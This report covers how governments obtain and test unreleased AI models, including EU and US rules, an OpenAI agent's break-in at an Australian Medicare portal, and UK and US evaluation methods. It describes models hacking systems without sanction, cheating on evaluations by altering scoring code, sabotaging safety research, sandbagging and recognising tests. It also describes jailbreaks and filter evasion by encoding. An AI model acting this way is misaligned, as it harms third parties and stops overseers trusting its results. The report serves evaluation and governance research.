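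The Commission has the strongest power to investigate further. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In May, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos from that date, LaCasse reported.

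A developer can avoid much of this by keeping a model off the European market. Regnier argued in April that Anthropic, as a signatory of the code, still had to assess and reduce risks from services it might or might not offer in Europe, according to The Star's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the AI Office had held regular technical meetings with the company under the code since August 2025. But the office still did not have the model when Sioli spoke in May.

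The American state laws are weaker than the EU's. They don't let regulators test a model, stop its release or insist on particular safeguards. California does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and can fine developers that make them in their reports, but only up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual sales would be $1.5 billion. Just Security also criticises the EU's rules, because they require developers to reduce risks without specifying by how much or how to measure the reduction.

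### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows what can happen when no law clearly obliges a developer to report. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards usual in public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

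OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI first told someone in Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

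Nobody at the agency noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff then needed until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI had sent the email 83 days after the break-in, so it was responsible for most of the roughly 92-day delay, but the Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

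Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He also told Altman he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, which adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

OpenAI reviewed its records and voluntarily reported a break-in that Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed. But the company also decided when to report it, whom to tell and how urgent to make the message sound. For nearly three months, the portal had a vulnerability that someone with worse intentions could have exploited.

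Reporting laws elsewhere might not have helped. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A break-in that exposed some non-public files probably doesn't qualify. The EU's duties mostly concern models on the EU market, and this was an internal agent. New York's law had not taken effect. Even if one of these laws had applied, the developer would have had to report to California, New York or Brussels, not to the government whose website its agent had entered.

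In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. The review also has chapters on cooperation with AI firms and on how agencies share information. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but it does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

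### Proposals for a standing channel

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, proposes regular reporting in place of occasional briefings. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should at least require domestic developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and their stocks of AI hardware, and should protect employees who speak out. His stronger options include outside audits, staff interview programmes, and inspectors based permanently at a company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are at power plants.

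Barnett wants the reports to start well before release because he thinks a sufficiently dangerous model is a problem as soon as it exists. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. A developer that deleted a model might therefore be unable to prove that no copy survived. On this view, a government that first hears about such a model a week before launch has missed its best chance to act.

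Readers who expect less extreme dangers can still accept much of the proposal. A monthly report on what a company's unreleased models can do would have been useful to CISA in March 2026 whether or not Mythos threatened humanity. The harder problem, which Barnett acknowledges, is that tests often miss important abilities and nobody can reliably turn a score into a level of risk. Officials could therefore receive a report every month and still not know which ones should worry them.

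Developers choose which evidence to give governments, but whistleblower protections can help employees tell officials what the company left out. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something worrying may have to rely on more general employment law.

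Reports also need competent readers. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios after the Mythos announcement that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time" and that meetings with companies need staff who turn the results into policy. Services Australia's inbox is a small example of this problem. A named contact in each country, on duty around the clock, would probably have saved several days in September at very little cost.

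If a developer informed only its home government, the information would not reach everyone affected, as Australia's experience also shows. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do, partly to build trust for later agreements. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend joint arrangements for reporting incidents across borders. They examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

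## How does a government test an unreleased model?

The American and British testing institutes have each published parts of their methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of the same work from the developer's side. Together these accounts cover most of an evaluation, from the initial agreement to retesting after a fix.

### The agreement

Testing is voluntary in both countries, so it starts with an agreement. The August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

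When CAISI added three more companies in May 2026, NIST summarised the renegotiated terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across government. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which would let evaluators use secret knowledge of how hostile states attack networks or make weapons.

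NIST's announcements omit the terms that would matter most in a dispute. They don't state how many days CAISI gets, which models count as "major", whether a developer must provide a version without safeguards, or whether it must wait for the results before releasing the model. They also don't explain how a model reaches a classified setting or who decides what the public may read afterwards. The word "frequently" suggests that CAISI sometimes gets only the version with safeguards.

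### Choosing the risks

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything, so evaluators decide which dangers to look for. CAISI concentrates on threats to national security. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, has a wider list. It covers help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on society (such as manipulating people's beliefs), models that act by themselves in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of safeguards.

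The institute then maps the steps by which an ability could lead to harm and designs the test around them. To test whether a model could help a beginner make a poison, evaluators should ask questions the way a beginner would, and they can take these from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. To test whether it could help with a cyberattack on a power station, they need more than one type of hacking task, because UK AISI found that performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use harmless stand-ins and work with specialists to check that these resemble the real thing.

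UK AISI also wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, since it is easy to explain away a bad score after seeing it. The institute described this as a long-term goal.

### Why testers want a version without safeguards

A developer can provide access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluators' software send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. UK AISI asks for both the version the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. The institute also wants to switch filters on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the institute's own examples.

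A government needs versions of the model with and without safeguards so that it can measure the model's abilities and its safeguards separately. If an evaluator asks how to make a pathogen more infectious and the model refuses, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but nothing about the model's knowledge of biology. A very knowledgeable model with strong safeguards and an ignorant model with none could both fail to give useful answers, but only the first would become dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights.

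Evaluators measure a model's ability by counting the tasks its helpful-only version completes, and its safeguards by how much work it takes to get past them in the release version. For example, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards for certain harmful requests, though this figure doesn't compare the models' abilities.

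Access to the unprotected version also helps testers attack the protected one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an easy version and then refine it against harder ones. The unprotected, or helpful-only, versions also helped them score harmful answers precisely. An answer that gets past the filters may still be useless, and testers can compare it with what the model produces without safeguards.

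Removing safeguards makes the test riskier. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents over 122 runs of its cyber tests, and lists reduced safeguards among the sources of risk.

### Tasks, elicitation and scoring

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three kinds of test, in which the model answered questions, worked as an agent with software tools until it finished a task or ran out of steps, or did further work while a scientist watched. Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped the American institute with the cyber tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

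Many agent tasks in cybersecurity are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. They are cheap to score because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Tests run by human experts cost more. The experts may take a model through a planned crime step by step, or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. The most expensive tests are human uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring what officials care about, which is how much a model adds to what a criminal could already do.

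A model may score poorly only because the evaluators didn't get the best out of it. Trying to draw out its best performance is called elicitation. In the o1 test, the version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Without these changes, the results would partly have reflected the formatting problems. NIST still warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests. Evaluators can also adjust the model's settings, fine-tune it, break its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it search the web or check its own work.

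Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if evaluators adjust their prompts until the model passes certain tasks and then report its score on those same tasks. UK AISI therefore uses separate sets of tasks for adjusting prompts and for testing. It doesn't claim to bring out the full ability that a determined attacker could.

Scoring open-ended answers is harder than scoring flags or multiple-choice questions. Experts write a marking guide, a second AI model applies it, and staff calibrate that model against human markers. Evaluators can also give marks for partial progress. If a model fails a ten-step attack, officials will want to know whether it stopped at the second step or the ninth, because if it nearly finished, the next model may well complete the attack.

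A score means little without something to compare it with. The institutes compared o1 with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To compare a model with people, evaluators have to decide how expert the people should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to make sure they try. Comparisons between models are fair only if evaluators put similar effort into getting good results from each. If they work on a new model for two weeks and an old one for an afternoon, some of the apparent improvement comes from their extra work.

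### The report, the fix and the retest

Both institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release. A developer can often repair a weak safeguard that testers find, but it can't easily remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, so it has to add protection or limit access to the model. NIST describes the improvements made under the American agreements as voluntary.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.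 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse lasted much longer. From May to August 2025, while OpenAI prepared and released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the software, the enforcement of OpenAI's rules and the training of its filters. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats safeguards across many harmful requests, required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and would probably have banned a real attacker before they could develop such a jailbreak.

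Anthropic says government testers hid harmful exchanges from its filters by encoding them. The company responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method, and it was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

The companies chose which of these episodes to publish, and a developer has little reason to describe a warning it ignored. UK AISI backs up part of their account in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirming that both companies gave it the in-depth access it needed, including tools and details of safeguards that the public doesn't have.

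### How UK AISI organises the work

CAISI has published less about its routine than UK AISI, so some of the apparent differences between them may only be differences in openness.

UK AISI tries to do as much as possible before the model arrives. Staff design the tests, choose the comparisons, set rules for elicitation and get a draft of the results report approved, so they can start testing as soon as they have access. Scientists call this preregistration, and it saves time and makes it harder for evaluators to change what they are testing after they see the results.

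The tests come in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If they show something worrying, staff spend another week or two on hand-made prompts, new attacks and some expert testing. A large jump in ability can lead to a third tier, which takes several weeks and consists of full expert testing, perhaps with human uplift studies. Testing in tiers saves effort on models that are no more dangerous than their predecessors. But if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts the better tests that might have found it. UK AISI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next.

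The institutes also used different challenges in o1's cyber tests. The American institute used 40 public ones, while 32 of the British institute's 47 were private. Public challenges and their solutions may have been in a model's training data, so private ones give better evidence of skill. The British government said early on that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, as techUK (2024) reported. Outsiders therefore can't check the quality of the private tests, although anyone can use Inspect, the software that UK AISI wrote to run its tests and released for free.

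UK AISI says in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates". In October 2026, it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers, even though risks were now emerging earlier, during development. A month before, Anthropic had reportedly declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

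### Three levels of access

Access can mean a few days of typing questions into a model or a month of studying its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates it into access to the model, information about the model and time to test it. The paper then defines three levels of access and matches them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

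Testers with black-box access, the lowest level, can send requests and read the answers, and sometimes also the reasoning a model writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets testers see everything, including activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a request) and gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output).

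| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Requests and answers; written reasoning; helpful-only versions; filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next words and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
| **Information** | Topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; brief statements about its own tests; how the safeguards work | Adds the methods behind the developer's tests and the settings used to run the model | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full test reports and staff access rules |
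| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **What testers can conclude** | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses | A more reliable upper limit on its abilities; how safeguards hold up under targeted attack | The most accurate estimate, including abilities or behaviour that questions alone would miss |
| **Risk to the developer** | Lowest, though leaked weaknesses could help attackers | Testers may work out the model's size and design; fine-tuning data could help criminals if it leaked | Testers might reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights; training methods could reach competitors |

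Grey-box access lets evaluators see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, so they can estimate the rate of rare dangerous answers from fewer tries. Without it, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, evaluators who ask 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and they would need about 3,000 tries to reduce that chance to 5%.

White-box access could reveal problems that evaluators would not find by asking a model any reasonable number of questions. These include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a request contains a secret trigger, and sandbagging, when a model does worse on a test than it could. But the evidence for these benefits comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues found no case by January 2026 of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, so nobody knew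 how much these methods would add to tests of the leading American closed models.

More of one kind of access can't fully replace another. A tester with a complete description of the training data may still miss a backdoor if they can't see inside the model, and a tester with only three days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents. The largest shortfall in practice has been time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although even the lowest level of access calls for 20 business days. UK AISI could have finished its automated tests in that time, but not its more thorough ones.

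The same institute has had quite deep access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two governments filter scores and design details, which Charnock and colleagues count towards the middle level. They argue that developers could offer this level generally with little security risk. That seems reasonable for the technical access, because companies have provided much of it before. Twenty business days may be harder to get, because a company expecting a rival's launch next week will not want to wait a month, and it may change the model in the meantime. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it hasn't decided how similar the two would have to be.

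### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have good reason to be careful about sharing unreleased models. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of accidental exposure. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators rather than governments, but the dangers are much the same.

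They rate permission to alter a model's weights as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Asking the model ordinary questions also carries some risk, because a person who collects enough answers can train a cheaper imitation of the model, a process called distillation.

To protect an unreleased model and sensitive information during testing, developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give each tester only the access the test requires, and issue passwords that expire when the test ends. They can also screen staff, keep records of each session, and let people read sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Contracts can forbid testers from disclosing what they learn or training other models on the model's answers, and can require them to destroy the data afterwards. These measures take up the time of the developer's staff,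 who may be busy preparing the release.

Governments have secrets to protect as well. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train its next model to do well on them, and questions about weapons might reveal what an intelligence agency knows. UK AISI therefore wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests. Hurel and colleagues instead recommend logging sessions and reviewing the pattern of questions to catch theft. A partial compromise would be to record who connected and how heavily they used the model, but not what they asked. That would expose a tester who sent a million requests in a night, though probably not one who sent a few very damaging ones.

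Secure enclaves could protect both sides better. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer would put in the model, the government would put in the test, and only an agreed result would come out. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method, could show that a particular model earned a particular score without revealing the weights or the questions. But Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large models, and enclaves need all parties online at the same time. If evaluators got only a score, they also couldn't read the model's answers to find out why it failed.

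For now UK AISI relies mostly on ordinary confidentiality practices. It assigns a code name to each main company and another to each pre-release test. Only people on a named list have access, and they can see only the material they need for their role. UK AISI was still working out what to tell a developer when a finding involves national security. After testing o1, it published its cyber and software results but withheld its biology results.

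## What have government tests found, and how far can they be trusted?

Most published government results concern hacking. Hacking ability is easy to score and fairly safe to discuss in public, whereas the American and British institutes withheld what they learned about o1's abilities in biology. Outsiders can therefore check official claims about hacking much better than those about weapons.

The two institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on o1 in December, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. In spring 2024, the best models could barely finish a beginner's hacking task. Two years later, one of the best models took over a simulated company network from start to finish.

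### Tests before release

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind of test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. In one of them, The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside a company's network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the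 computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

The evaluators told Mythos to attack, gave it a way into the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Its results were still improving at that limit. But nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

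UK AISI later described this work as pre-deployment testing, without giving the dates or saying how long it had access to the model. The results appeared after Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations, and UK AISI doesn't claim to have influenced that decision.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. It points out that ability can jump without a new model release. This matters for early access because evaluators may get a version that the developer is still improving. But ten attempts is a small number. If the two versions were equally good and solved the range nine times in twenty between them, the newer one would still finish at least three ahead about 18% of the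 time by chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI also tested that spring, solved the range three times in ten, as often as the first Mythos checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people cited GPT-5.5's similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. The scores also support Clark's remark that Mythos was not a special model, since a rival matched it on this test within weeks.

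UK AISI also estimates how fast these skills are growing. It measures the length of each of its shorter hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

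### Tests after release

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and finished its assessment on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with three American models, with these scores in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
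|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models at answering science questions but fell far behind them on longer practical tasks. Whether Mythos looks exceptional also depends on the test. It was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks on Chrome's engine but slightly behind it on the capture-the-flag challenges.

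To compare models across many tests, CAISI uses a method from the scoring of human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's chance from 50% to about 91%. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

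Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. Official tests can therefore correct a developer's advertising as well as its warnings.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how requests were worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without saying why. These findings could not affect the release because the weights were already public. Anyone who runs the model privately can also remove its safeguards.

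UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately on its own tasks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes used different hacking tasks and reached similar answers, which makes the finding more believable than either result alone. However, UK AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether open developers will repeat the big jumps of April, so an open model won't necessarily match Mythos on the same schedule.

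The institutes worked together, and faster, on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so defenders learned roughly what to expect before the planned release of the weights. The institutes tested the model on 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine. It never managed to run any code it liked, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

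Government testers have had a more direct effect on safeguards than on release decisions. In the clearest case, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, partly by using the agent itself, and OpenAI quickly fixed them. CAISI attacked the released version, so this was mainly a success for testing after release, although OpenAI says early access had helped the team learn how the system was built. Working with OpenAI in 2025, UK AISI found settings that let harmful material pass in or out of the company's products without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them. NIST confirms that the institutes' work led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

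UK AISI has also tested what a model does without being asked. On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. According to the trade news site Forkast, the model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into software repositories.

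### Scores that come out too low

Small choices in how a test is set up can change a model's score by more than the difference between two competing models. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also says that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint Kimi report, but CAISI had given it 21.4% two weeks earlier. The gap is nearly three times the standard error CAISI had published, so something in the set-up had probably changed.

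American models may also have scored below their full ability in CAISI's comparison, because CAISI switched off their outer filters but left in place the training that makes them refuse requests. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Token limits have a similar effect. For its estimates of growth, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges, so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this limit, and all six every time without it. Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the limit, so the institute could no longer tell how much harder a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing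 existing tests* (2026), describes the same problem across the field, warning that models master in months tests that were meant to challenge them for years.

A score near 100% can understate a model's ability as badly as poor elicitation can. UK AISI is building harder cyber ranges with active defences, which should also make the tests more like real attacks.

### Models that cheat

Models sometimes complete a task in a way the evaluators did not intend. NIST's *Background*, the opening part of a CAISI write-up on the subject, lists cases from other evaluators. Models have altered the code that scores them and have found a bug's fix in the project's records of later changes. When the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many test questions, models' scores fell by about 15%.

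*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI built an AI tool to search transcripts of its past tests for similar behaviour. The search exposed gaps in CAISI's rules. For one set of hacking challenges, the instructions didn't forbid models from looking up solutions online. For another, they didn't require models to use the particular flaw under test, so a model could try to knock the target offline with a generic attack instead. CAISI has since rewritten these rules, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It now runs coding tests entirely offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites.

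Testing a model without internet access may make it look weaker than it is, because real attackers use the internet. But open access is dangerous, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* showed in the summer, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Another AI model counted the attempts and may have missed some. In one test, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

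Evaluators can't rely on models to identify their own cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. Some considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing results. The institute knows of no cheating that has inflated its published scores, but it can't rule it out completely.

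The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models cheat more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of standard tests and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more. UK AISI saw no clear trend, but it tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to settle the question. UK AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does.

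Successful cheating usually makes a model look better at a task than it is, so it tends to cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. It can also reveal a skill that the evaluators weren't measuring. For example, a model that breaks into the scoring software instead of solving the puzzle has shown some hacking skill. Cheating does more harm when evaluators compare models, because a model that follows the rules can score lower than an equally capable one that doesn't.

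### Models that recognise a test

Models can also pick up clues that they are in a test. In an exercise UK AISI described in April 2026, its staff put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

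Whether a model's ability to recognise a test spoils the results depends on what the test is for. If evaluators tell a model to break into a network and it does, it has the skill whether or not it recognised the exercise. A model could still hide a skill by failing on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Recognition is a much bigger problem when evaluators want to know what a model would do unprompted, because it may behave differently in an obvious test than in real use.

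UK AISI ran into this difficulty when it tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a second-hand summary, reports a sabotage rate of 7% for Mythos Preview when it had to continue work already under way, against zero to 4% for the other models. It also reports that the researchers thought these rates might be too low because the models recognised the test. If so, the ranking of the models could also be wrong, since the model that recognised the test most often would look the safest.

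The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples when the model was reasoning at length. This makes UK AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks harder to interpret, though it doesn't invalidate it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because it treats the simulation as harmless. Evaluators would need to compare the simulations with records of real use to tell which happened.

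### Rare successes and short tests

Suppose a model tries a task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Statisticians usually set the 95% upper confidence limit at the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which here is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. So the model could still succeed almost 10% of the time. When every attempt fails, evaluators can approximate the limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

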